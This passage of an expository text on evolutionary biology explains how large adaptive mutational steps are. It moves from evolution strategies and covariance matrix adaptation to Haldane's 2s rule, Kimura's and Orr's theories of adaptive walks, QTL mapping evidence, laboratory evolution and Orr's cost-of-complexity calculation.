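| (1,100) | 3.14 | 0.031 |
| (27/27,100) | about 20 | about 0.20 |

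With a hundred offspring, averaging the best 27 brings more than six times as much progress per generation as keeping only the best one. This saves a great deal of time for an engineer who can test all hundred designs at once, but the strategy does no better than (1+1) in total trials. As the number of offspring λ grows, its progress per trial approaches the same maximum of 0.202, with the same 27% of trials selected, so halving the distance to the optimum still takes about 3.4n trials. A refinement weights every offspring by its rank and moves away from the worst ones. This raises the limit to 0.5 per trial and reduces the number of trials to about 1.4n, which is still proportional to n.

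### Learning unequal directions

On the sphere, quality depends only on distance from the optimum, but in a real design one variable may need adjusting by a hundredth of a millimetre and another by several centimetres. Two variables may also have to change together, as when lengthening a part only helps if it also becomes thicker. The surface of quality then resembles a narrow valley at an angle to the axes. Steps short enough to stay within its width make little progress along its length, so a strategy with the same σ in every direction needs far more trials than on a sphere with the same n.

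*Covariance matrix adaptation*, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the 1990s, learns the shape of the valley from the steps that succeed. It draws its steps from a normal distribution with a covariance matrix C. The diagonal entries of C set how much each variable tends to change, and the other entries set how strongly pairs of variables change together. At the start, the distribution is usually round. After each generation, the method averages the better offspring, giving the best ones more weight, and then updates the matrix:

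C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ is the step that produced a selected offspring, divided by σ, and wᵢ is its weight. The product yᵢyᵢᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of components of this scaled step, including each component with itself. For example, if a successful step has a scaled component of +2 in each of two variables, all four entries for that pair are 4. Later steps then tend to be longer in that direction and to change both variables the same way. The small constants c₁ and c_μ determine how quickly new information replaces old.

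The vector p, the *evolution path*, is a sum of the population's recent movements in which older movements count less. The method needs it because a step and its exact opposite produce the same table of products, so the tables alone cannot show whether successive moves point the same way. In the path, moves back and forth cancel, while repeated moves in one direction add up. A similar path controls the overall step size, σ. If this path is longer than a purely random series of moves would produce, the steps have been too small and σ increases. If it is shorter, σ decreases.

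On a smooth valley with a single lowest point, C gradually comes to match the valley's shape. The method then takes long steps along the valley and short ones across it, which has the same effect as stretching the space until the valley becomes a sphere. From then on, the number of trials needed is again proportional to n. But the method must first learn the n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers in C, which come to 5,050 for a hundred variables and about half a million for a thousand. The number of trials needed to learn them all grows roughly as n², so evolution strategies for large neural networks do not use the full matrix.

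Covariance matters for biological populations too. Buerger found that an unfavourable pattern of variation among traits can keep a population from climbing a ridge, even if it starts on or very near the ridge. He also found that one pattern of variances and covariances gives the fastest evolution along the corridor. His populations have to climb with the pattern they inherit, while covariance matrix adaptation revises its pattern after every generation.

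## Why many small improvements are lost, and how large adaptive steps are

A natural population loses most of its improvements to drift, unlike an evolution strategy. Haldane calculated the probability of this loss in 1927, three years before Fisher published his geometric argument.

### Haldane's 2s rule

The University of British Columbia's *Probabilistic Model* sets out Haldane's assumptions. In a population of constant size, each parent leaves one child on average, while a carrier of the mutation leaves slightly more, 1 + s. The actual number varies by chance and follows a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used for counts of independent events.

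Under these assumptions, a carrier has no children with probability e^−(1+s). For a mutation with a 1% advantage this is 36.4%, compared with 36.8% for a neutral one. After ten generations, 83% of mutations with the 1% advantage have disappeared, compared with 84% of neutral ones, so the advantage makes almost no difference while the mutation is rare.

Let P be the chance that a carrier's line of descent survives in the long run. The line dies out only if none of the carrier's children founds a surviving line. The number of children who do so again follows a Poisson distribution, with mean (1 + s)P, so

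1 − P = e^−(1+s)P.

If s and P are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)P + P²/2. Cancelling the common terms leaves sP ≈ P²/2, and therefore

P ≈ 2s.

A mutation with s = 0.01 survives 2% of the time, so it has to arise about 50 times on average before one copy becomes established. A mutation with s = 0.001 survives 0.2% of the time and has to arise about 500 times. The 2s rule overestimates survival when the advantage is large. At s = 0.1 it gives 20%, while the full equation gives 17.6%.

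Population size (N) doesn't appear in the formula because a beneficial mutation is mostly at risk of being lost early, while few individuals carry it. Once a hundred individuals carry a mutation with a 1% advantage, it has about an 86% chance of lasting, whether the population is a million or a billion. The formula holds only when s is well above 1/N. Below that, drift dominates and the mutation behaves almost like a neutral one.

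The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), who extended the theory to mutations with any degree of dominance, credited Fisher with the first quantitative treatment of the problem, in 1922. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, by McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), suggests that Fisher left the problem out of his geometric argument because he, like Haldane and Sewall Wright, believed that selection works mainly on variants already present in a population. The loss of single new copies matters much less if many individuals already carry the useful variants.

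### Kimura's correction

Kimura brought the two calculations together in 1983, in his book *The Neutral Theory of Molecular Evolution*. Small mutations are more likely to help, but large ones are more likely to survive drift when they do help. If the advantage of a helpful mutation is proportional to its length, its chance of survival is too, and the rate at which mutations of scaled size x become fixed is proportional to

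x(1 − Φ(x)).

This product is zero for vanishingly small mutations, rises to a maximum of 0.170 at x = 0.75, and then falls.

| Scaled size x | Chance of helping | x(1 − Φ(x)) | Rate using the actual gain (maximum = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.154 | 0.98 |
| 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.165 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.170 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.159 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.17 |
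| 3 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Mutations with x = 0.1 are twice as likely to help as those with x = 0.75, but only about a quarter as likely to reach fixation. The smallest mutations therefore contribute almost nothing to adaptation, even though they are the most likely to help.

In the last column, advantage is no longer assumed to be proportional to length. Longer steps lose more to sideways movement, so the average gain of a helpful mutation grows more slowly than its length, and the peak moves down to x = 0.61. The engineers' (1+1) strategy makes its fastest progress at exactly the same step size. The two match because, under the 2s rule, a mutation's chance of fixation is proportional to its gain. The rate of fixation at each length is therefore proportional to the average gain per mutation, counting harmful ones as zero, which is the progress rate.

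Mutations of intermediate size can still be quite small. With a hundred traits, x = 0.75 corresponds to a step of 0.15z. Kimura's result also assumes that mutations of all lengths are equally common. If mutations half as long were twice as common, their greater frequency would cancel the factor x and restore Fisher's curve, and the smallest mutations would again be the most likely to become fixed. The 2s rule therefore undermines Fisher's conclusion but does not establish how large adaptive mutations are.

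### From one step to a whole walk

Kimura's curve applies to a population at one distance from the optimum. The differences between two species, or between a population before and after it adapted, result from many substitutions made at different distances. To account for this, Orr worked out in 1998 the sizes of all the mutations fixed over an adaptive walk.

When a population has covered half the distance to the optimum, a mutation must be half as long to have the same scaled size x. If mutations of all lengths are equally common, the population then faces the original problem on half the scale. When the number of traits, n, is large, the average fixed mutation reduces the distance by a fraction of about 1.6/n. With 25 traits that is 6.4%, so the average remaining distance begins 1, 0.936, 0.876. The average length of the fixed mutations shrinks by the same proportion at each step, so it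 also forms a geometric sequence. Both quantities halve after about eleven substitutions.

The lengths of fixed mutations are distributed differently over the whole walk than at any single distance from the optimum. At each distance, they form a hump like Kimura's, which narrows and moves towards zero as the population approaches the optimum. Long mutations can come only from the early part of the walk, while short ones can come from any part. For a population with 25 traits that covers 90% of the distance, the combined frequencies are roughly as follows, with lengths as fractions of the original distance.

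| Length of fixed mutation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative frequency | 100 | 50 | 26 | 14 | 7 |

The frequency of adaptive steps roughly halves with each increase in step size of a tenth of the original distance to the optimum. Because the frequency falls by a roughly constant factor over equal intervals, step sizes are approximately exponentially distributed. The fit is imperfect for the smallest steps, partly because drift removes most of the tiniest improvements.

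An exponential distribution has a long tail, so the largest mutation in a walk is much larger than the average one. The walk in the example takes about 35 substitutions, and the largest of 35 draws from an exponential distribution is about four times the mean. That makes the largest mutation somewhat more than half the original distance to the optimum. Orr described the largest mutation as far larger than Fisher's argument implied.

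A long mutation doesn't necessarily bring the population much closer to the optimum. If the largest step in this example came first, it would typically cut the distance by only about 10%, because most of the movement would be sideways. Orr (2002) made the same qualification in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation* and connected it with the cost of complexity he had calculated two years earlier. "Large" in this theory refers to the total change in the phenotype, so a mutation can alter an organism conspicuously while improving its fitness only modestly.

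Most of the steps in Orr's adaptive walks are small, as Fisher expected, but a few large ones account for much of the phenotypic change. The University of Rochester, where Orr worked, overstated this result in 1998 when it announced that he had reversed Fisher's argument.

### Orr's simulations of 1999

In his 1998 analysis, Orr included cases in which small mutations were more common than large ones, but he assumed that all mutations shrank in proportion to the population's distance from the optimum. This kept the mathematics simple, but he conceded that it might be unrealistic for many traits. Nothing obvious would make a gene's mutations smaller just because the organism had become better adapted.

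In 1999 Orr therefore simulated populations whose mutations kept the same distribution of lengths throughout the walk. Each population had 25 traits and began at distance 1 from the optimum. Mutation lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 in one set of simulations, and a gamma distribution with the same mean but even more very short mutations in another. Orr recorded the fixed mutations after populations had covered 75%, 90% and 95% of the distance. Each exponential case yielded more than 12,000 substitutions from 200 to 500 walks, and each gamma case yielded more than 16,000 from 250 to 750 walks. The lengths of the fixed mutations were nearly exponential in every case.

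An exponential distribution of adaptive steps is less surprising when mutation lengths are also exponentially distributed. The result is more informative when all mutation lengths are equally common, because the exponential shape must then come from the walk. Orr found the same shape for several other distributions that look alike at every scale. For the remaining distributions, he said that small mutations must be more common than large ones and that the average mutation must be short compared with the starting distance. He considered both conditions likely in nature, though he had little direct evidence about the lengths of new mutations.

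Orr also dealt with a practical problem. Nobody can measure the effect of a mutation on every trait an organism has, so geneticists usually measure one trait or a few. If a mutation has total length r, its average effect on a single trait, ignoring the sign, is

√(2/π) · r/√n,

or about 0.16r with 25 traits. In 1,000 simulated walks that covered 90% of the distance, the effects on single traits were only roughly exponential. The trend remained when some traits started much further from their best values than others, when a sudden change in the environment displaced the population in a random direction, and when Orr combined several traits into one measurement. These walks took about 32 substitutions each, close to the 35 expected from the calculation above.

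The simulations tested whether the result depends on the supply of mutations and the choice of trait. They kept the model's other assumptions, including a stationary optimum and mutations that become fixed one at a time. If the optimum moves, for example, the remaining distance need not shrink, and the argument for a geometric sequence no longer applies.

### A similar result for DNA sequences

Traits in Fisher's model can take any value, so adaptation can continue endlessly in ever smaller steps. Orr wondered whether this alone explained why a typical substitution contributes so little, and in 2002 he analysed a model of DNA sequences, which can change only in discrete steps. A gene 1,000 letters long has 3,000 variants that differ from it by one letter. After a change in the environment, a few of these may be fitter than the existing sequence, and the chance that each fitter variant will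 be the next to reach fixation is proportional to its advantage.

The model draws the fitness of each variant at random, so it needs no traits or distances. It uses a result from the statistics of extreme values. For many common distributions, the average gap between the best and second-best variants is twice the gap between the second and third, and three times the gap between the third and fourth. If exactly two variants are better than the existing sequence, the better one is the first to become fixed in three cases out of four.

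Over a complete walk, the first substitution and the largest one provide a large share of the total gain in fitness. The selection coefficients of the fixed mutations, apart from the smallest, are again roughly exponentially distributed. This similarity to Fisher's model is encouraging, but the exponential distribution there describes the length of steps in trait space, while in the DNA model it describes gains in fitness. Both models also treat fixation in the same way, so their agreement cannot confirm that this treatment is correct.

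### When mutations compete

All these calculations treat a population as a single point, which is accurate only if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next arises. Geneticists call this condition *strong selection and weak mutation*. Selection only has to be strong compared with drift, so an advantage of 1% is more than enough in a large population.

For a gene in a population of N individuals with two copies each, McCandlish and Stoltzfus give a cautious rule of thumb that far less than one new mutation should arise, on average, while a neutral mutation spreads to fixation. Fixation takes about 4N generations. If each copy mutates with probability u per generation, the population produces 2Nu new mutations per generation, or 8N²u by the time the neutral mutation is fixed. With N = 1,000 and u = one in a million, that is 8 mutations, even though the population produces only one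 every 500 generations on average. Helpful mutations spread faster than neutral ones, so an adaptive walk may tolerate larger populations than the rule suggests. McCandlish and Stoltzfus consider it an open question how well such models describe natural populations.

The condition is hardest to meet in organisms that reproduce asexually, such as most laboratory microbes. Sexual reproduction can combine helpful mutations from two individuals in one descendant. Without it, the mutations stay in separate, competing lineages, and the spread of one lineage eliminates the other, a process called *clonal interference*.

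When helpful mutations begin to compete with each other depends on the population size N and how often such mutations arise. If a fraction U of births carries a new helpful mutation with advantage s, about NU such mutations arise per generation and 2sNU of them survive drift. A survivor needs roughly (ln N)/s generations to spread. In that time, about 2NU ln N rival mutations become established, whatever the value of s. If U is one in a million, that number is 0.2 in a population of 10,000, 2 in a population of 100,000, and over 300 in a population of ten million.

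Clonal interference is a second obstacle for small improvements. A mutation with a 1% advantage may survive its first generations and spread to thousands of individuals, then be displaced by another with a 3% advantage. The mutations that fix therefore have larger advantages on average than the 2s rule predicts, and they take longer to fix.

When mutations are even more frequent, new ones keep arising in lines that already carry others, and whole groups of mutations compete. Moura de Sousa, Alpedrinha and colleagues (2016), in *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model*, simulated this in asexual populations that started at half the maximum fitness. Most populations had 10,000 members and up to 100 new mutations per generation, including harmful ones. Mutations often rose in frequency together and became fixed at the same time, in groups called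 *cohorts*. The first cohorts to become fixed were largest when mutations were frequent and had small average effects on fitness. The number of traits had little effect on the size of these first cohorts.

Moura de Sousa and colleagues then followed populations for 30,000 generations. The cohorts generally shrank as the populations approached the optimum, until most mutations fixed one by one. When the average effect of a mutation on fitness was only 0.1% or 0.3%, this shift took a long time, and cohorts of four to eight mutations were more common in populations with more traits.

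One set of simulations of Fisher's model, with 100,000 individuals and ten traits, produced patterns like those in a yeast experiment in which an average of 25 mutations were present at once and six became fixed. The similarity is weak evidence that yeast evolves as the model describes, because the researchers chose the settings to match the experiment.

Adaptive steps are harder to measure when mutations spread together in cohorts. A cohort can carry along a harmful mutation, or one whose benefit is too small for it to have spread alone, so a mutation's fixation doesn't show that it succeeded on its own. A sudden rise in fitness may also come from several mutations instead of one large one. The problem is worst early in an adaptive walk, when Orr's theory predicts the largest single steps.

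## Evidence that some adaptive mutations have large effects

In 1992, six years before Orr published his theory of adaptive walks, he and the geneticist Jerry Coyne reviewed the case for micromutationism and concluded that it might be correct but lacked strong support. Some adaptations seemed to depend on many genes of small effect, while others clearly involved *major genes*, which alter a trait considerably on their own. According to Milligan, Hayward and Sella (2025) in *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response*, Orr and Coyne saw that the few clear cases of adaptation known at the time involved large changes, while the argument for many small ones relied on debatable theory and indirect evidence.

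Kimura's correction was one of their theoretical objections. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* lists three more. If there are several fitness peaks, a mutation that overshoots one may land on the slope of another. A mutation's side effects may be much milder in some traits than in others. Finally, as John Maynard Smith suggested, a developing organism may compensate for part of the damage.

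The indirect evidence included breeding experiments, in which traits usually respond smoothly to selection. Quantitative geneticists explained this with the *infinitesimal model*, in which very many genes each have a tiny effect. Alan Robertson calculated in 1960 that a population under this model needs 1.4Nₑ generations to get halfway to the limit of what selection can achieve, where Nₑ is its effective size, or 70 generations if Nₑ is 50. Douglas Falconer noticed that fruit flies and mice often reached the halfway point much sooner, as they would if some genes had large effects. Orr cites this as a reason for doubt, though Falconer warned against drawing firm conclusions.

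Orr and Coyne also complained that most genetic analyses lacked the power to detect major genes. They hoped molecular methods would settle the question.

### How trait mapping works

The main new method was mapping *quantitative trait loci* (QTLs), the stretches of DNA that cause a measurable difference. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* (Cooper 2024) explains that researchers cross two populations that differ in a trait and then breed the hybrids with one another. Each of the resulting plants or animals has its own mixture of the two original genomes. The researchers measure the trait in all of them and use markers spread along the chromosomes to identify which population each stretch of DNA came from. If plants with one version of a marker tend to be taller than plants with the other, a gene near that marker probably affects height. The region often contains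 many genes, so finding the right one takes further work.

Geneticists usually express the effect of a locus as the share of the trait's variance that it explains. Suppose plants with two copies of the "tall" version average 4 cm taller than plants with none, and plants with one copy are halfway between. A quarter of the plants have two copies, half have one and a quarter have none, so the locus contributes a variance of 2 cm². If the total variance in height is 20 cm², the locus explains 10% of it.

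### Monkeyflowers, sticklebacks and beach mice

The monkeyflower *Mimulus lewisii* has pink flowers that bumblebees pollinate, while its relative *M. cardinalis* has red flowers that hummingbirds pollinate. A locus called *YUP* determines whether the petals contain yellow pigments. H. D. Bradshaw and Douglas Schemske swapped the two species' versions of this locus by crossing hybrids back to each parent species for four generations, each time choosing plants with the other species' *YUP*. The resulting plants shared about 97% of their genome with the parent species. For each species, they set out about 50 plants of either colour at random in a Californian meadow and counted pollinator visits.

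| Plant | Flower colour | Bumblebee visits per 1,000 flower-hours | Hummingbird visits per 1,000 flower-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. lewisii* | Pink (normal) | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| *M. lewisii* with the other *YUP* | Yellow-orange | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| *M. cardinalis* | Red (normal) | 0.15 | 189 |
| *M. cardinalis* with the other *YUP* | Dark pink | 10.9 | 168 |

The exchange increased hummingbird visits to *M. lewisii* 68-fold and bumblebee visits to *M. cardinalis* 74-fold. Both ratios are imprecise because the observers saw only one hummingbird visit to the pink flowers and two bumblebee visits to the red ones. But hummingbirds made 200 visits to the yellow-orange flowers, so the direction of the effect is clear.

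A mutation with a large effect on pollinators may not benefit the plant. The yellow-orange flowers received only 26% as many total visits as the pink ones. Bumblebees would have to become nine times scarcer relative to hummingbirds before the two colours drew equal numbers of visits. The mutation could therefore help only if the plant's surroundings changed substantially.

The field experiment may also have measured the effect of more than one gene. In *Taxon-specific, phased siRNAs underlie a speciation locus in monkeyflowers* (2023), Liang, Chen and colleagues identified *YUP*, a gene whose small RNA molecules block a regulator of yellow pigment. They inserted the *M. lewisii* version into orange-flowered plants, and all 30 resulting lines had dark pink flowers. The *M. cardinalis* version had no effect in 41 lines. One gene is therefore enough to change the colour. But *YUP* lies next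 to two other flower-colour genes, and the two species' chromosomes hardly ever exchange pieces in that region, so Bradshaw and Schemske probably transferred those genes too. One of them controls anthocyanins, the red and pink pigments. According to *Flower color as a model system for studies of plant evo-devo*, flowers with more anthocyanin attract more hummingbirds and fewer bees.

Threespine sticklebacks provide two more cases. Marine sticklebacks have bony plates along their sides and spines on the pelvis, and many freshwater populations have lost one or both. Most of the variation in the plates maps to a single locus, *Eda*. The pelvic spines don't develop in fish that lack a stretch of DNA that switches on the gene *Pitx1*, and several freshwater populations have lost this stretch independently.

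*Adaptive Variation in Beach Mice Produced by Two Interacting Pigmentation Genes* reports that a few interacting genes determine the colour pattern of a beach mouse subspecies. A single amino acid change weakens signalling by the protein that *Mc1r* encodes, and another gene, *Agouti*, has become more active. The mice had moved into a new habitat where their old colour was probably far from the best one, and Orr's theory predicts large steps under those conditions.

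Such cases are unusual among mapped traits. Cooper cites two surveys, one of 1,950 loci for 662 plant traits and the other of 1,034 loci for 28 stickleback traits. In the plants, 83% of the loci each explained less than a fifth of the variance in their trait, and 55% explained less than a tenth. In the sticklebacks, the figures were 88% and 70%. Only *Eda* and *Pitx1* behaved like the simple dominant genes in Mendel's peas.

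### Evolution in the laboratory

Researchers can observe adaptive steps in microbes as they happen. Most experiments start with a single asexual individual, so all adaptation has to come from new mutations, as in Orr's theory. Tenaillon mentions a 1951 experiment in which one type of bacterium after another took over the population within a few hundred generations. In Richard Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*, single mutations produced gains of up to 10%, which is far too large to fit the idea that beneficial mutations are too slight to study.

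The design of an experiment can make adaptive steps look larger than they typically are. Researchers usually transfer only a small sample of the microbes to fresh medium, and a new mutation that is still rare may be left out. In an experiment with the virus φX174, this almost completely excluded mutations with an advantage below 10%, according to *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*. Ten of the 23 mutations in that experiment appeared in more than one population, a sign that they were beneficial, but they provide little evidence about how common smaller improvements are.

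Christina Burch and Lin Chao studied that question in 1999 with a virus that carried a harmful mutation. Tenaillon reports that small populations of the virus recovered through many beneficial mutations of small effect, and that Burch and Chao inferred that small improvements are more numerous than large ones. The inference makes sense because a small population produces few mutations, and these are usually of the common kinds. A large population produces more mutations and is more likely to include a rare large improvement, which then outcompetes the small ones. The size of the steps by which an organism adapts can therefore depend on its population size.

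In 2012, Tenaillon and colleagues evolved 114 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2 °C. Selection acted on a few functional systems in the cell, but many different mutations could alter each system, sometimes hundreds within one gene. These mutations differed slightly in their benefits and side effects. The result supports the simplification in Fisher's model that traits form a continuous space. DNA changes in discrete steps, but a continuous space is a reasonable approximation if hundreds of slightly different improvements are available.

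### Why large effects are easier to find

Rockman (2011), in *The QTN Program and the Alleles That Matter for Evolution*, argued that geneticists had found so many large effects because their methods could detect little else. Orr and Coyne, by contrast, had complained that older methods could miss major genes.

The number of plants or animals in a mapping study determines the smallest effect it can report. Under a common criterion, the data must be a thousand times more probable with a gene at a given position than without one. In a study of 100 plants, a locus passes only if it appears to explain at least 13% of the variance. A locus that really explains 5% usually goes unreported, and if it passes by chance, its published effect is more than twice the true one. With 1,000 plants, the threshold falls to about 1.4%.

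A trait can appear to have genes of large effect even when it has none. Rockman cites simulations in which a huge number of genes had tiny effects, yet mapping still detected a few large ones. Neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, so when several happen to change a trait in the same direction, they look like one gene of large effect.

This weakens one apparent success of Orr's theory. Cooper points out that the effects in the plant and stickleback surveys closely match Orr's predicted distribution, with many small effects and few large ones. But Rockman notes that mapping studies are expected to produce a lopsided distribution even if every gene has the same effect. The surveys also measure explained variance, whereas Orr's distribution describes the length of a step. Explained variance grows with the square of the effect, so a gene with twice the effect explains four times as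 much variance.

The choice of traits is another source of bias, because researchers prefer conspicuous differences that seem likely to have a simple explanation. Rockman examined a catalogue of 331 mutations known to matter in evolution. About a third came from domesticated species. More than a tenth were changes in just two genes that make insects resistant to insecticides, and some of those increased resistance up to 11,300-fold. By contrast, after hundreds of person-years of work on wing shape in fruit flies, geneticists had mapped dozens of loci but had not identified a single responsible mutation. The best candidate explained less than 1% of the variance in one population and none in another.

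Rachel Brem and Leonid Kruglyak measured the activity of 5,727 genes in 112 offspring of a cross between two yeast strains. They did not choose these traits for their simplicity. Most activity levels were highly heritable, but for more than 40% of those, they could not link the variation to any region of the genome. Many genes of small effect would explain this.

### Adaptation by small shifts in many genes

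If a trait depends on many existing variants, a population can adapt without fixing any of them. Suppose 1,000 variants each have a frequency of 50% and add half a millimetre to an animal's length per copy. An animal can carry two copies of each variant, so if selection raises all the frequencies to 51%, the average animal becomes 2 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 10 mm longer. That is almost one standard deviation of the genetic variation in length, but the change at any one gene is too small to distinguish from drift.

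Human height has the kind of variation this requires. Rockman reports that geneticists found 44 variants associated with height in studies of more than 90,000 people. The largest effect was 0.06 standard deviations, or about 4 mm, and all 44 together explained less than a tenth of the heritable differences. Milligan and colleagues cite later estimates that more than 100,000 variants affect height.

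These studies measure existing variation, so they are only indirect evidence of how past adaptation happened. Henrique Teotónio and colleagues ran a more direct test by selecting fruit flies in one direction for over 100 generations and then in the opposite direction for 50. The flies' traits changed greatly, but gene frequencies shifted only modestly and then partly reverted, and the flies' overall genetic diversity did not change.

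Evidence from natural populations is weaker. Rockman points to the scarcity of fixed differences among human populations, even though new mutations have had enough time to spread. But Milligan and colleagues think direct evidence for adaptation through many small shifts is still lacking. Researchers look for this kind of adaptation by adding up tiny differences across many variants, so even a slight error from differences in ancestry can look like selection.

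The best reason to doubt that nearly all adaptation comes from small changes in many genes is that the same genes are often involved repeatedly. *Impacts of pleiotropy and migration on repeated genetic adaptation* notes that different species often respond to the same pressure through mutations in the same gene. This would be surprising if mutations in thousands of genes could serve equally well. The evidence from variation within populations may differ because it concerns a different process. That variation may mostly reflect a balance between mutation and selection around a stable optimum, whereas the repeated changes happened while populations were adapting to something new.

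The large effects can still be real despite detection bias. Rockman accepts the stickleback and insecticide cases as genuine adaptations and disputes only that they are typical. Milligan and colleagues calculate that even a mapping study with 100 second-generation hybrids should usually detect large adaptive changes where their theory expects them, provided that the two species separated recently and that smaller variants contribute a fair share of the variation. If so, failing to find a large effect in such a study is some evidence that there isn't one.

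### Which conditions favour large steps

Milligan and colleagues model a single trait in a sexual population that has long been at its optimum, which then suddenly moves. The population already has many variants of small effect. If its average is a distance D from the new optimum, the frequency x of a variant with a large effect a changes each generation by about

Δx ≈ (a/V) · [D − a(½ − x)] · x(1 − x),

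where V measures the width of the fitness peak. When the variant is rare, the bracket is positive only if D is greater than a/2. This is Fisher's limit of twice the distance to the optimum, here in one dimension.

Meanwhile, the small variants also move the population towards the optimum, so D shrinks. If D falls below a/2 while the large variant is still rare, selection acts against the variant and eventually removes it. The variant can reach fixation only if its frequency passes about one half in time, because above that frequency the bracket stays positive even when D is zero.

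Large steps therefore need a distant optimum and little existing variation. In one example with 5,000 individuals, the small variants alone halve the distance to the optimum about every 170 generations. With ten times as much variation, that would take about 17 generations, leaving the large variant far less time to spread. Estimates for human height suggest that the optimal height would have to change by more than 30 standard deviations, or roughly two metres, before large-effect variants could become fixed.

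Fisher thought real populations stayed close to an optimum that kept moving, and Rockman cites an experiment with the alga *Chlamydomonas* in which a gradually moving optimum favoured smaller mutations. But according to *Fluctuating selection*, field studies often find strong selection in one direction, although researchers may choose to study the cases where they expect it.

The contribution of large mutations also depends on how often they arise, and in the model it is greatest when about one arises in the whole population per generation. If they are very rare, small variants may bring the population to the optimum before any large mutation arises. If they are common, several spread at once and together bring the population to the optimum before any one of them reaches a frequency of one half.

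Adaptation from existing variants favours smaller effects than adaptation from new mutations. A single new copy with an advantage of 10% has a 17.6% chance of surviving drift, almost 90 times the chance of a copy with an advantage of 0.1%. But if 500 individuals already carry one copy each, the variant's chance of surviving is about 63% with the smaller advantage and nearly 100% with the larger, which is less than twice as high. Selection around the old optimum also keeps large-effect variants rare before the environment changes.

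Gene flow can reverse this. Migrants from a place with a different optimum keep bringing in locally harmful genes. If migrants make up 1% of each generation, their genes will swamp a variant with a local advantage of 0.1%, but one with an advantage of 5% can persist. Genes also move in the other direction. Milligan and colleagues note that an ancient version of *Eda* that reduces armour survives at low frequency in marine sticklebacks and has repeatedly helped them adapt to fresh water. The fish that colonized new lakes and streams did not need a new mutation to get this large-effect variant.

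## Orr's calculation in 2000 that complexity slows adaptation

Orr's 1998 and 1999 studies described the size of the steps in an adaptive walk, but not how long the walk takes. In 2000, Orr calculated how fast fitness rises as a population approaches its optimum, and how that speed depends on the number of traits, n.

According to the extracts in *Orr HA 2000 Adaptation and the cost of complexity*, the calculation assumes a sexually reproducing population in which each individual carries one copy of every gene and all evolution comes from new mutations that each arise only once. Every mutation has the same length r and a random direction. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* adds the assumptions that each mutation spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next one arises, and that drift never fixes a harmful mutation. This last assumption leaves out backward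 steps, which are most common in small populations close to the optimum.

Orr's rate is easiest to follow with time counted in mutations instead of generations. If each of N individuals produces an average of μ new mutations per generation, the population produces Nμ mutations per generation. For example, a population of 10,000 with μ equal to one in 100,000 produces one mutation every ten generations on average. With time counted in mutations, population size and mutation rate affect only the conversion to generations, so the effect of n can be considered separately.

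### The rate as a product of three factors

A mutation moves the population closer to the optimum only if it helps and then survives drift. The expected progress per mutation is therefore

(chance that it helps) × (chance that a helpful mutation becomes fixed) × (average gain of a fixed mutation).

As in Fisher's argument, the chance of helping is 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n/(2z) is the scaled size. The net gain in distance, with y a standard normal number, is

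g = (r/√n)(y − x).

The chance of fixation depends on the gain in fitness. Orr used the bell-shaped function w = exp(−z²/2), on which a small reduction g in the distance raises fitness by a fraction of about zg. The selection coefficient is therefore s ≈ zg, and by Haldane's rule the mutation becomes fixed with probability 2s, or 2zg. To find the average for helpful mutations, let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x (not the engineers' progress rate, which has the same symbol), and let

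A(x) = φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x)).

This is the average of y − x over all mutations, with harmful ones counted as zero. The average gain of a helpful mutation is (r/√n) · A(x)/(1 − Φ(x)), and its average chance of fixation is 2z times that gain.

Fixed mutations gain more on average than helpful ones in general. A mutation with twice the gain is twice as likely to survive drift, so each gain has to count in proportion to its own size. This brings in the average of (y − x)², again with harmful mutations counting as zero:

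M(x) = (1 + x²)(1 − Φ(x)) − xφ(x).

The average gain of a fixed mutation is (r/√n) · M(x)/A(x). When the three factors are multiplied, 1 − Φ(x) and A(x) cancel, and the distance to the optimum changes by

dz/dt = −(2r²/n) M(x) z per mutation.

M(x) is 0.5 for vanishingly small mutations, 0.075 at x = 1 and 0.006 at x = 2.

Fitness rises by a fraction z for each unit of distance gained, so the rate of fitness gain is

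dw/dt = (2r²/n) M(x) z² w.

Since z² equals −2 ln w, the same rate is −(4r²/n) M(x) w ln w, which is positive because the logarithm of a fitness below 1 is negative. In Tenaillon's shorter derivation, the logarithm of fitness rises per mutation by twice the average of s², counting harmful mutations as zero. The advantage s is squared because it affects both the mutation's chance of surviving drift and the fitness gained when the mutation spreads to the whole population. Halving the advantage of every helpful mutation therefore makes adaptation four times slower.

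The equation treats the distance to the optimum as falling smoothly, but in a real population it stays the same for a long time and then changes abruptly. The equation therefore describes the average of many populations better than the history of any one.

### Where the number of traits enters

For example, two organisms, one with ten traits and one with a hundred, might both be at distance 1 from the optimum and have mutations of length 0.2.

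| | n = 10 | n = 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a mutation helps | 0.376 | 0.159 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a helpful mutation becomes fixed | 0.088 | 0.021 | 4.2 |
| Average gain of a fixed mutation | 0.071 | 0.018 | 3.9 |
| Expected progress per mutation | 0.00235 | 0.00006 | 39 |

Fisher's analysis covers only the chance that a mutation is beneficial, which falls by a factor of 2.4, but adaptation slows 39-fold overall. Orr therefore described the cost of complexity as considerably larger than Fisher's argument suggested.

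Most of the difference comes from the forward part of the step. A step of length 0.2 typically moves an organism with ten traits forward by 0.063, and one with a hundred traits by 0.02. The smaller forward movement reduces a helpful mutation's advantage, and so its chance of surviving drift, by a factor of about √10, and it reduces the gain from a fixed mutation by about the same factor. Together these reductions produce the 1/n in Orr's formula. M(x) accounts for the remaining factor of 3.9, because the same step has a larger scaled size in the more complex organism.

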